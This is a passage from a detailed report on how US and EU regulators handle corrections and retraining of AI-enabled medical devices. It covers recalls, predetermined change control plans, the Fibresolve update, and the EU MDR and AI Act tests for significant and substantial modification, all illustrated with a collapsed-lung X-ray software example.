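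Two exceptions offer some help. Article 59 allows a national authority to authorise a device that has not completed its conformity assessment if its use is in the interest of public health or patient safety. The authorisation normally applies only in that country, and the manufacturer has to justify its request. The second exception covers older devices still on sale under certificates from the EU's previous rules. These devices lose their transitional status if the manufacturer significantly changes their design. However, a design change made as part of a corrective action does not count as significant if the authority has assessed and accepted it, according to guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities agree on how to apply the Regulation. This exception does not cover devices certified under the current Regulation.

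Article 20 of the AI Act will add a similar duty once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to medical devices. A provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities and any notified body that certified it. Article 20 contains no exemption from a new assessment where the correction needs one.

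### When the model never worked well for some patients

The exemptions work least well when a model has performed poorly for one group of patients from the start. Suppose the manufacturer of the X-ray software tested it on 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, 100 of whom also had emphysema. Emphysema can leave large air pockets in the lungs, which make a collapse harder to recognise. The software flagged 92% of the 900 patients without emphysema and 72% of the 100 with it. Overall it flagged 900 of the 1,000, so the FDA cleared it at 90% sensitivity.

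After release, the manufacturer notices the weakness. If hospitals see 100 such emphysema patients a month, the software misses 28 of them, compared with 8 if it worked as well for them as for everyone else. Over a five-month review, that would mean 100 additional missed patients.

The manufacturer retrains the model, and sensitivity for patients with emphysema rises to 90%. The old model had always met its specification, so retraining did not return it to specification. The manufacturer made the change to reduce a known risk, which in the FDA's view suggests that a new 510(k) is needed. The manufacturer also could not easily argue that the harm is too unlikely to matter, because the FDA advises judging a software risk by its severity alone when its probability cannot be estimated.

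K95-1 may not help, for two reasons. First, it applies only to recalls, which correct violations of the law, and a device that performs as cleared may not have violated the law. The repair might still count as a recall if the label contained no hint of the weakness for doctors. Under US law a device is misbranded if it is dangerous to health when used as its label recommends, and the manufacturer or the FDA could conclude that this one is. Second, the retrained model would need extensive testing on patients with and without emphysema, and K95-1 sends such repairs through ordinary review.

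If a coding error had caused the same 20 extra misses a month, the harm to patients would have been identical, but the manufacturer could have released the fix as soon as it had tested it.

The distinction makes sense because the FDA has already reviewed the behaviour that a coding fix restores, whereas nobody outside the company has examined how a retrained model behaves. If retraining lowered sensitivity by two percentage points among the 900 patients without emphysema, the loss would cancel the gain of 18 patients in the smaller group. The exemption depends on how much is already known about the repaired device, not on how much harm the defect causes.

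That rule disadvantages patients who were poorly represented in the original tests. A manufacturer that tested few of them will have set no separate performance requirement for them, so it has no specified performance to restore. If the specification required at least 85% sensitivity in each major group, a shortfall in any of them would be a departure from specification. That would strengthen the case for a recall, although retraining could still change results in other groups and so need review.

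### The three X-ray repairs

In the original example, the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% on a new make of X-ray unit. This leaves 50 more patients a month without an alert, and a delay in treating a collapsed lung can be fatal, so any of the three repairs would count as a correction made to reduce a risk to health. The manufacturer would have to report it in the United States and, in most cases, treat it as a field safety corrective action in the EU. The routes to release differ:

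| Repair | United States (510(k) device) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the file reader | Release after testing if the cleared specification already covers the new files | Release after testing if the certified design stays the same |
| Lower the threshold for the new units | Ask the FDA to assess it during a recall, and release it before clearance if the FDA agrees | Check with the notified body first, as performance changes |
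| Retrain the model | Wait for clearance, and ask for a faster review | Expect to wait for the notified body |

K95-1 could matter most for the threshold change. Because the manufacturer can work from stored scores, it may be able to satisfy reviewers without a new study. If reviewers accepted its evidence in two weeks, about 25 more patients would go without an alert in that time, compared with about 250 during an average radiology review. The time needed to collect enough confirmed cases from the new units would add to both figures. The FDA might also decide that the evidence is insufficient and send the change through the traditional route.

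Retraining would have to wait in both places unless the regulator had authorised it in advance. If the new units are spreading quickly, the manufacturer may do best to release a lower threshold first and retrain later, even though the lower threshold causes more false alerts until then.

### Measures that need no new model

While a repair is under review, the manufacturer can warn users, restrict the device or switch it off, often within days. In the United States, these steps can count as corrections, which the manufacturer has to report if they reduce a risk to health. In September 2026, for example, the FDA's *CDRH New* page listed GE HealthCare's correction for its Portrait Core Services monitoring software as an update to the instructions for use.

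The manufacturer of a 510(k) device must check whether a new warning or restriction needs review. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) covers labelling and applies the same legal test as the software guidance. For high-risk devices, a special supplement lets the manufacturer issue new warnings before approval. In the EU, a field safety corrective action can consist of advice to users.

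A useful warning about the X-ray software would tell hospitals that it misses about one in five collapsed lungs on the new units, twice the miss rate it was cleared with. It would ask staff to move X-rays from those units to the top of the list by hand if the patient has sudden chest pain or breathlessness. A general reminder to use clinical judgement would not give staff a specific action to take.

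Switching the software off on the new units could make things worse. Suppose radiologists read flagged X-rays after 10 minutes and unflagged ones after 70, but would read every X-ray after 60 minutes without the software. With the faulty software running, 400 of the 500 patients wait 10 minutes and the 100 it misses wait 70, an average of 22 minutes. With it off, all 500 wait 60 minutes, which is 10 minutes less for the 100 missed patients but 50 minutes more for the other 400.

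The balance would change if the fault caused the software to flag nearly every image, since the reading order would then be useless. It would also change if a hospital used the software to decide which X-rays a radiologist need not read. A radiologist might then never see the X-ray of a patient the software missed, so the hospital should stop using the software on the new units immediately.

A manufacturer can sometimes prepare a better option before the fault appears. If the FDA has cleared the software with several alert thresholds for hospitals to choose from, a hospital can switch to a lower one the same day. The manufacturer would still have to tell hospitals how the lower threshold performs on the new units, because the published figures come from other machines.

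Warnings also take time to reach hospitals. In an announcement carried by TechNation, the FDA described a pilot scheme to tell the public about corrections that are likely to be the most serious kind of recall before it formally classifies them. It was still issuing these "early alerts" in September 2026. But staff can overlook or forget a notice, and new staff may never see it. When a restriction applies to particular X-ray units, the hospital can enforce it more reliably by changing how those units send images to the software.

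## Predetermined change control plans

A retrained model normally needs review before release. With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), part of that review happens in advance. In a marketing submission, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result will count as a pass. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make and release the listed changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan.

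The FDA thus approves a method for changing the model rather than examining each changed model before release. The main safeguard is that the manufacturer sets the pass marks before seeing any results and must hold back any version that misses them.

### From discussion paper to law

The FDA had already used similar reasoning for ordinary devices. Its 2024 draft guidance for all kinds of devices, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, gives expiry dates as an example. Since 2017, a manufacturer has generally been able to extend a device's expiry date without a new 510(k) if it uses the test method from its cleared submission. In April 2019 the FDA applied the idea to AI in a discussion paper, where it introduced the term PCCP and asked the public 18 questions.

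Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis on December 29, 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a manufacturer does not need a new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. The section covers all devices that need a 510(k) or a PMA, whether or not they use AI. For De Novo devices, the FDA relies on its general power to classify new device types.

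The FDA may clear a plan for a 510(k) device only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes and remains substantially equivalent to its predicate after them. The first condition stops a manufacturer from selling an inadequate device on the promise of improving it later. The FDA may also require the plan to include performance requirements, instructions that are updated as the device changes, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

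Section 515C also requires a competitor that uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise the competitor could claim equivalence to a model the FDA had never examined. An updated version can serve as a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

The FDA's webinar *Draft Guidance* (2024) explained that section 515C took effect without further regulations. The agency could therefore authorise plans while it was still writing guidance on them. It published a draft for AI-enabled devices in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it has to persuade reviewers that its own approach is sound.

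The FDA (2025) reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025. The newsletter of The FDA Group, a consultancy, reports that the agency removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The 2024 text had linked the guidance to the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, whose principles include protection against algorithmic discrimination. The submission requirements seem essentially unchanged. The FDA's summary of the reissue describes the same three-part plan, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists a decision flowchart and example scenarios like those in the 2024 text.

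### The three parts of a plan

The Description of Modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the device should have afterwards. It also states how often the manufacturer expects to update the device, and whether all hospitals will receive the same version or some will receive one adapted to their own patients. Finally, it states whether people or software will carry out the updates, because automatic updates raise further problems. The FDA describes three types of change that may be suitable:

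- better performance after retraining on new data, with the same kind of patients and the same kind of input
- new sources of input, such as another make of scanner, or a limited extra input such as the patient's age
- use in a specific group of patients within the population already covered, after retraining on more data from that group.

The Modification Protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. In FDA slides titled *FDA Perspective*, Guerrieri (2025) explains that the description covers "what" the algorithm is meant to become, while the protocol covers "how" it will change safely.

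In the Impact Assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes, including the risk of bias. It compares the device with and without each change, explains how the tests control the risks, and considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Suppose a plan for the X-ray software covers both retraining and a separate alert threshold for each type of X-ray unit. Thresholds chosen for the old model may not suit the retrained one. The assessment should identify this problem, and the protocol should require the manufacturer to recalculate the thresholds after each retraining.

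### The four components of the protocol

The FDA recommends that the protocol cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures for every planned change. It suggests a table that links each change to its methods, since several changes may share a data-collection method but each change needs its own performance test.

**Data management** covers the collection, labelling and storage of new data. The manufacturer describes which patients and hospitals the data will come from, and how it will establish the reference standard, which is the correct answer for each case. For a collapsed lung, this might be the agreed reading of three radiologists. The manufacturer must also keep test images away from the model's developers. If it plans to reuse test images, the FDA asks how it will prevent the developers from gradually learning what is in them.

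**Retraining** covers the parts of the model that may change and the events that will trigger retraining. A manufacturer might retrain after collecting a certain amount of new data, at fixed intervals or when it detects drift. A manufacturer that intends to change the model's structure, and not just its internal values, should justify each change.

**Performance evaluation** sets the study design, the measures of performance, the statistical tests and the pass marks. The FDA recommends comparing a new model with both the original device and the latest version. The manufacturer should also check that a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity, doesn't cause an unacceptable loss in another, such as specificity. If a new version fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release that version. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if an investigation finds that the cause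 was unrelated to the plan, such as someone loading the wrong image files. Without this rule, a manufacturer could keep repeating the test until a weak version passed by chance.

In the **update procedures**, the manufacturer explains how it will deliver the new version to hospitals, what it will tell them about its performance, and how it will monitor for harm afterwards. The FDA asks whether hospitals can refuse an update, whether the manufacturer can return devices to the previous version, and how it will detect a fall in performance among particular groups of patients. The label should state that the device has an authorised plan, but describe only the changes already made.

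The plan removes the wait for an FDA decision but does not reduce the amount of testing. The FDA still expects the manufacturer to produce the same information it would otherwise have submitted and to keep it on file.

### A monitor with fewer false alarms

The FDA illustrates its guidance with imaginary devices. One is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Too many false alarms can lead staff to ignore real ones, so the manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce them. Under the plan, the false-alarm rate must fall by a statistically significant amount, and sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's. This non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of performance allowed in a new version.

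The FDA gives no figures, so those in this example are invented. Suppose the original device detects 90% of episodes of instability and the margin is two percentage points. The manufacturer runs both versions on recordings of 2,000 episodes. The original detects 1,800 and the new version 1,790, a loss of half a percentage point. The two versions disagree on 80 episodes, so the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity runs from a loss of about 1.4 points to a gain of about 0.4. Even the largest loss in that range is within the margin. If the false-alarm rate has also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the new version without a submission.

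Suppose the manufacturer has only 400 episodes. The original detects 360 and the new version 358, which is the same half-point loss, and the versions disagree on 16 episodes. The interval runs from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about 1.5. The true loss could exceed two points, so the new version fails. The plan therefore has to specify the number of episodes in the test as well as the margin.

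The manufacturer compares each new version with the original device for the same reason as with unplanned changes: several small losses can add up.

In a second scenario, the manufacturer finds that its retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The FDA would require a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing predictions, and because doctors would respond differently to an early warning than to an alarm about current instability.

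### A ventilator update that falls outside its plan

In another of the FDA's examples, software recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider then enters. The manufacturer had little data on patients with a particular condition when the FDA authorised the device, so its plan allows it to retrain the model at individual hospitals once it has more. The variability of the retrained model's recommendations on breath size and air volume per minute must fall within a set range, and the model must meet set thresholds for patient outcomes and harmful events.

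In the successful scenario, the manufacturer collects the data, follows the protocol and meets the pass marks. It then updates the software at the hospitals concerned and revises the label. In the unsuccessful scenario, the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. Because of this departure from the protocol, it needs a new submission even though the change itself was planned.

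The reference standard determines what a performance figure means. Suppose the plan for the X-ray software requires a CT scan to confirm each collapsed lung, but the manufacturer can't obtain enough scans and uses radiologists' reports on the X-rays instead. Radiologists tend to miss small collapses on X-rays, and the software probably misses many of the same ones. Those cases would no longer count as collapsed lungs, so the measured sensitivity would rise and the same pass mark would be easier to meet, although the software had not improved.

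A manufacturer can reduce this risk by naming an acceptable alternative in the plan, such as a panel of three radiologists when no CT scan is available, and justifying it to the FDA in advance.

### The limits of a plan

Every planned change must keep the device within its intended use. It should generally also stay within the indications for use, which state the condition and patients the device is for, because the FDA finds it hard to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for new conditions or patients. In one of the agency's examples, which closely resembles the X-ray software, a device flags chest X-rays that show a misplaced feeding tube. Its plan covers retraining for higher sensitivity and adding new X-ray machines. If both updates pass their tests, the manufacturer can release them. The manufacturer then trains the model to detect a collapsed lung too, with the same sensitivity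 and specificity as for feeding tubes. That function needs a new submission regardless of how well it performs.

A plan should also contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The FDA warns in its draft guidance for all devices that it may be unable to decide on a plan with numerous or wide-ranging changes. If the agency and the manufacturer cannot agree on a plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and still obtain authorisation for the device.

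A plan can be specific without naming products. In another example, software for analysing skin lesions was tested with one camera, and the plan allows any smartphone or tablet whose camera meets a minimum specification. Under this plan, the manufacturer can add two new phones after testing them, but it cannot add a heat-sensing camera, which is a different kind of input, or offer the software directly to patients.

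Changing a plan usually requires a new submission. A Special 510(k) may be enough if well-established methods exist for evaluating the change, but a manufacturer adding its first plan must use a Traditional 510(k) or an Abbreviated 510(k), which relies on FDA guidance or recognised standards. Adding a first plan to a radiology device already on sale could therefore take about five months of review.

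If a manufacturer changes a device in breach of its plan, the device would generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded", two legal terms for products that a company may not sell. The FDA can ask a court to order the seizure of such devices or to stop their sale. A manufacturer does not have to use its plan, and it may file a new submission for a change that the plan covers. The FDA urges manufacturers to consult it before making a departure they think is too small to matter.

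### Safety problems and recalls

The FDA's August 2024 draft for all devices lists a "change to address a recall or safety issue" among those that are generally not appropriate for a plan, even though these rules suggest that a plan would be a good way to speed up safety fixes. It is on the lists for both moderate-risk and high-risk devices, and FDA staff repeated it in the webinar.

The draft's examples show that a plan can include improvements but generally not repairs of reported dangers. A plan for a pacemaker could include a minor software change that estimates battery life more accurately, but not one made because the pacemaker had failed to deliver pacing after sensing errors. A plan for a sleep apnoea app could include an algorithm change that reduces false positives, based on data from ordinary use.

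The FDA does not explain this exclusion, but there are reasons for it. A safety problem often shows that the manufacturer's original risk analysis missed something. The tests in the plan rest on the same analysis, so a repaired device might pass them and still have the fault. In a recall, the FDA also needs to look at the cause and at devices already in use. Section 515C requires the device to be safe without its planned changes, so a plan is not meant to make an unsafe device safe.

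The argument against the exclusion is that it depends on the reason for a change, regardless of how well the manufacturer can test it. Suppose the X-ray software's plan covers retraining whenever sensitivity on a type of X-ray unit drops by three points. If the manufacturer detects the drop early, it can retrain under the plan. If it learns of the drop from hospitals that have missed collapsed lungs, the same retraining, with the same tests, addresses a safety issue and may need a new submission. Patients would then wait longer for the more urgent repair.

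The exclusion also gives manufacturers a reason to describe a safety fix as a routine improvement. The duty to report corrections limits this to some extent. Section 515C removes the need for a new submission, but a manufacturer that updates a device under its plan to reduce a risk to health must still report the correction.

The draft's authority over AI-enabled devices is uncertain. The final AI guidance has no such exclusion, and it names drift as a possible trigger for retraining. The draft also excludes changes that may need new clinical data, whereas the successful ventilator update in the AI guidance depends on clinical performance data that the manufacturer collects later. In May 2026 the FDA's page still marked the document as a draft, not for implementation. HLC's *AI as health care* lists its completion among the FDA device centre's priorities for 2026, and the agency has said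 that it may then revise the AI guidance to match.

If the exclusion survives and extends to AI, a manufacturer whose device has a dangerous defect will have to use the routes available without a plan. The draft is narrower still for high-risk devices, limiting plans to minor changes and manufacturing changes.

### What a plan would have done for the X-ray software

A plan written before the new X-ray units appeared could have covered all three repairs to the collapsed-lung software:

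| Repair | Change listed in the plan | Test in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the file reader | Use with any X-ray unit that meets a stated image format and quality | Performance on the new units equivalent to that on the older ones |
| Lower the threshold for the new units | A separate threshold for each type of unit, within a stated range | Minimum sensitivity and specificity on confirmed cases from that type of unit |
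| Retrain the model | Retraining on images from additional units, for the same intended use | Higher sensitivity on the new units, with any loss on the older ones inside a set margin |

If the cleared specification already covered the new files, the manufacturer could repair the file reader without a review and would not need the plan for it. The plan would matter most for retraining. Suppose the manufacturer takes six weeks to collect confirmed cases, retrain the model and test it, while 50 patients a month go without an alert. With a plan, it could then release the new version, and about 75 more patients would have gone without an alert. Without a plan, it would also have to wait for a radiology review, which takes about five months on average, and the total would be about 325.

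That comparison assumes the FDA would accept the retraining as a planned update. The manufacturer already knows the software is missing collapsed lungs, so the agency could instead treat the retraining as a change to address a safety issue.

A plan would be more useful if the manufacturer applied it before the defect reached patients. In the FDA's feeding-tube example, the manufacturer designed the device for specific X-ray machines and adds others only after testing. If the maker of the collapsed-lung software did the same, hospitals would know that it did not yet support the new units. The manufacturer would find the drop in sensitivity during testing, retrain the model and then add the units. The update would be an ordinary extension of compatibility rather than a safety fix. But until the new units were added, their X-rays would have no supported AI triage, and hospitals might send them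 to the software anyway.

A plan is less likely to help when a weakness comes as a surprise. The manufacturer could have planned to retrain the model for patients with emphysema, since they belong to the population already covered. But it would have had to suspect the problem before release, and then it could have collected more of those patients' images from the start. The FDA also distinguishes between improving the model and making a claim about the result. In an example about shoulder ultrasound, the manufacturer wants to advertise better performance in some of the children whom the device already covers. The manufacturer needs a new submission because the plan did not mention this claim.

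### Plans in use

Few new AI-enabled devices have a plan. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, counted 12 PCCPs alongside 86 AI-enabled devices authorised in the second quarter of 2026, about one for every seven devices. The count covers only three months and doesn't show how many manufacturers went on to use their plans.

Manufacturers rarely publish the results of updates made under their plans, but IMVARIA has done so for Fibresolve. The software analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish this disease from more than 200 other lung diseases, sometimes by surgical biopsy. The FDA authorised Fibresolve with a PCCP in 2024 through the De Novo route (DEN220040).

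*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update. Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 combines the original model with a second one that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1. The company trained the second model on patients from the same group it had used for version 1, none of whom were in the test.

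The plan required the new version to meet the original study's targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. It also set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points against version 1. The team ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study, 83 of whom had the disease. Surgical tissue was available to support the diagnosis in 94.7% of cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
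|---|---|---|
| All 300 patients: sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| All 300 patients: specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| 137 patients with thin-slice scans: sensitivity | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| 137 patients with thin-slice scans: specificity | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Doctors are meant to use Fibresolve on the thin-slice scans, which are more detailed. Version 2 passed the non-inferiority test easily. Across all 300 patients, sensitivity rose by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 9.1) and specificity by 1.4 points (−0.5 to 3.7).

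The study is good evidence that version 2 is not much worse than version 1, but weak evidence that it is better. The two versions gave different answers for only about 10 of the 300 patients. The published percentages imply that version 2 was right on roughly eight of these and version 1 on roughly two, a difference that could be due to chance. Each version found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, so neither was much help with early disease.

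Using the same patients for both versions means that differences between patients cannot explain the result, but it also has drawbacks. The scans came from two US centres and dated from 2005 to 2018, so they cannot show how either version performs on today's scanners. The company also knew how version 1 had performed on these patients before it built version 2.

The 10-point margin is wide for a device that finds 41% of cases. A new version that lost nearly 10 points would miss almost a quarter of the patients whom version 1 had found. The company based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, which was about 31%. The margin therefore depends on the uncertainty of the original study, and a smaller study would have justified an even wider one. The confidence interval does not show how large a loss would be acceptable to patients.

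Fibresolve's update shows that a manufacturer can add a second model and new inputs under a plan. Because nobody urgently needed the improvement, it does not show whether a plan allows a manufacturer to make repairs quickly.

### International principles

In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, published a document known as N90. The IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) covers all medical device software, with or without AI. It sets out five principles. A plan should:

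- be focused and bounded, with specific changes inside the original intended use
- follow the risks of the device and its changes
- rest on evidence gathered throughout the device's life
- be transparent to users
- take account of the whole life of the product, from development to use.

The recommended plan has the same structure as the FDA's, although the Modification Protocol is called a Change Plan. Pass marks should be numerical, statistically sound and clinically meaningful. The document is not binding and does not define which changes are acceptable, so it does not settle whether a plan can include safety fixes.

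The IMDRF acknowledges that a submission with a plan takes longer to prepare and costs more at the start, which can delay the device's launch and reduce the early return on investment. Regulators have more to review, in some countries within the same legal deadline. The manufacturer must also track the combined effect of its changes, and may have to file again if it revises the plan. The IMDRF suggests that a manufacturer worried about delay leave the plan out of its first submission and include it when it first files for a change. The device would then have no plan during its first period of use, when its weaknesses on new equipment or unfamiliar patients are likely to emerge.

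Countries differ in whether they accept such plans, and the EU has its own rules on predetermined changes. Japan has run a comparable scheme since 2020, in which the regulator confirms a manufacturer's planned improvements in advance. Health Canada accepts PCCPs for machine-learning devices under guidance it published in 2025. The UK's regulator joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing principles for these plans in 2023, and has proposed allowing them as part of its reform of device law. Australia had no dedicated scheme in 2025. Each country also has its own test for when a change needs review, so a manufacturer might release an update immediately in one country and wait months for permission in another. Hospitals would run different versions of the same product in the meantime.

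## Significant change and substantial modification in the European Union

EU law has two tests for whether a changed AI-enabled device needs a new review. The main test under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is whether the change could affect the device's safety or performance. The test under the AI Act is whether the change is a "substantial modification", meaning one that was not planned at the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. The AI Act's test will apply to medical devices from August 2028. A change can meet one test and not the other, so manufacturers will have to apply both.

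### Changes to a device certified under the MDR

Manufacturers often use "significant change" for any change that needs a notified body's approval. In the MDR, the phrase appears mainly in the transitional rules for older devices. For a device certified under the MDR, the duty to seek approval depends on the type of certificate.

The notified body must approve any change to a Class III device that could affect safety and performance, and it decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. This rule, in section 4.10 of the MDR's Annex IX, does not include the word "significantly", as the US 510(k) rule does, so read literally it covers smaller changes.

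For Class IIa and IIb devices, Annex IX requires manufacturers to report substantial changes to their quality system or range of devices, and retraining one model arguably changes neither substantially. The duty to report retraining comes from section 4.9 of Annex VII, which requires notified bodies to have contracts under which manufacturers submit planned changes to an approved design, an intended use or a claim. Notified bodies must also have a procedure for judging how significant each change is.

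As a result, a private contract partly sets the threshold for a Class IIb device. Two manufacturers with similar products could have different duties, because one notified body might ask to see every retrained model and another only those that change the published performance figures.

Annex X offers another route, in which the notified body examines a representative example of the device, called the type. This route suits manufactured goods better than software. If the manufacturer narrows the device's intended purpose, the notified body can approve the change with a supplement to the certificate, but any other change of purpose requires a new application.

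The MDR sets no general deadline for a notified body's decision on a change, so the EU has no equivalent of the FDA's 90-day goal. It does limit certificates to five years. At renewal, the manufacturer must give the notified body a summary of all changes since the original approval, including any it has not yet reported, such as small revisions that each seemed too minor to mention.

Retraining the collapsed-lung detector would need approval if the device is in Class III, and almost certainly if it is in Class IIb, because retraining changes the approved design and its performance.

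### Devices still sold under old certificates

The MDR replaced older EU directives in May 2021, but it allows many devices that met the directives to stay on sale for a time. Under Article 120, this period ends on December 31, 2027 for Class III devices and some implants, and on December 31, 2028 for most others. The later date also applies to software that manufacturers could certify themselves under the directives but that the MDR moved into a higher class. To use the extra time, a manufacturer had to apply for an MDR certificate by May 26, 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by September 26, 2024.

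The device must also undergo no significant change in its design or intended purpose. This condition was originally in Article 120(3), and a 2023 amendment moved it to paragraph 3c. It is stricter than the ordinary MDR rule, which lets a manufacturer with an MDR certificate ask its notified body to review a significant change and add a supplement. Notified bodies may no longer extend old certificates to changed devices, so the changed version needs a full MDR certificate before anyone can sell it.

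The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance MDCG 2020-3 helps manufacturers decide whether a change is significant. It contains a set of flowcharts, and a "yes" on either design or purpose is enough. The software chart, as the group published it in 2020, counts these changes as significant:

- a new operating system or component, or a major change to one
- a new or modified architecture or database structure, or a changed algorithm
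- an algorithm that replaces a decision the user used to enter
- a new diagnostic or therapeutic feature, or a new way of exchanging data with other systems
- a new user interface or a new way of presenting data.

Bug fixes, security updates and changes to the software's appearance or efficiency are generally not significant. Narrowing the intended purpose isn't either. If a manufacturer is unsure, it can ask the notified body to confirm in writing that a change is not significant. The guidance is not binding, and the group revised it in 2023.

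The chart was not written with machine learning in mind, and it does not clearly classify retraining. A notified body would have good reason to call a retrained model a changed algorithm, since it gives a new score to every image. A manufacturer could argue that the algorithm is the same because only the model's internal values differ. If the X-ray software were on an old certificate, its manufacturer could correct a faulty file reader within weeks but could not retrain the model without full MDR certification, unless the authority accepted the retraining as part of a corrective action.

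### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems in general and sets its strictest requirements for those it classifies as high-risk. An AI-enabled device is high-risk if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and the MDR requires a notified body to assess the device. According to the table in guidance by the MDCG (2025), this includes all Class IIa, IIb and III devices but only a few in Class I. A device's MDR class determines its status under the AI Act, but that status does not affect its MDR class.

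Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after the provider (in most cases the device's manufacturer) has put the system on the market, and which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's technical requirements or modify the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

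Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act set technical requirements for risk management, the quality of training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Many of these overlap with the MDR, but the rules on logging and on risks to fundamental rights go beyond it.

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a substantial modification needs a new conformity assessment, even if only the hospital that already uses the system will use the modified version.

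Two parts of the definition are difficult to apply. The first is the word "affected". Retraining that improves accuracy for every kind of patient affects the system's accuracy without putting compliance at risk. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. That suggests a broad reading, under which an improvement could count as a substantial modification.

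The other difficulty is intended purpose, which the Act defines to include the specific context and conditions of use. Suppose the manufacturer of the X-ray software tells hospitals to stop using it with the new X-ray units until a repair is ready. Under a literal reading of Article 3(23), this restriction modifies the intended purpose and could require a new conformity assessment, an absurd result for an urgent safety measure. The manufacturer could argue that the original assessment already covered the narrower use. Unlike the MDR's Annex X and MDCG 2020-3, Article 3(23) does not expressly address restrictions.

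The European Commission's notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists substantial modification among the topics of guidelines planned for 2026. Such guidelines do not bind courts, but notified bodies are likely to follow them.

### Changes planned at the first assessment

Article 43(4) of the AI Act contains an explicit exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Under point 2(f) of Annex IV, this documentation should contain a detailed description of the predetermined changes and the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. Point 6 requires a record of the changes actually made.

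Most medical AI uses locked models, which the exception for learning systems does not mention. However, the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. A manufacturer that retrains a locked model once a year under an assessed plan therefore has the same protection under this definition.

The AI Act requires less detail about planned changes than the FDA does for a PCCP. It doesn't call for a separate protocol or impact assessment, and it doesn't expressly require pass marks. It also has no counterpart to the FDA's draft exclusion of changes that address a recall or safety issue, so the text of the Act would allow a manufacturer to describe retraining in response to missed diagnoses as a planned change. A notified body would still have to be satisfied that the plan keeps the system compliant, and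 might well ask for the same tests and margins that the FDA expects.

The timing of the plan limits the exception more than its content does. The plan must be part of the initial conformity assessment, so a manufacturer cannot add one later without another assessment. Devices already on sale have not had an AI Act assessment, so none has a plan that counts under the Act.

### When a hospital or supplier makes the change

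Organisations other than the manufacturer may also change a model. For example, a hospital might retrain its X-ray software on its own images. If that is a substantial modification, Article 25 of the AI Act makes the hospital the provider of the modified system and gives it all of a provider's duties. Article 16 of the MDR has a similar rule for anyone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance.

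The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened the original provider's duty to help in this situation. The provider must hand over enough documentation to assess compliance, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. A provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This opt-out is of little use to the maker of a diagnostic device because the device is already high-risk.

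A change can also come from a supplier. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that a device may be built on another company's general-purpose model. If the supplier retrains that model, the device can behave differently in the clinic even if neither the hospital nor the device manufacturer has changed anything, and the manufacturer may learn of the change only from its own monitoring. Khan and Saeed add that a manufacturer may have no contractual right to the supplier's documentation, and recommend making access to it a condition of purchase. A manufacturer can reduce the risk further by insisting on a fixed version of the model, so that an update reaches the device only after the manufacturer has tested it and applied both legal tests.

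### How the two tests meet

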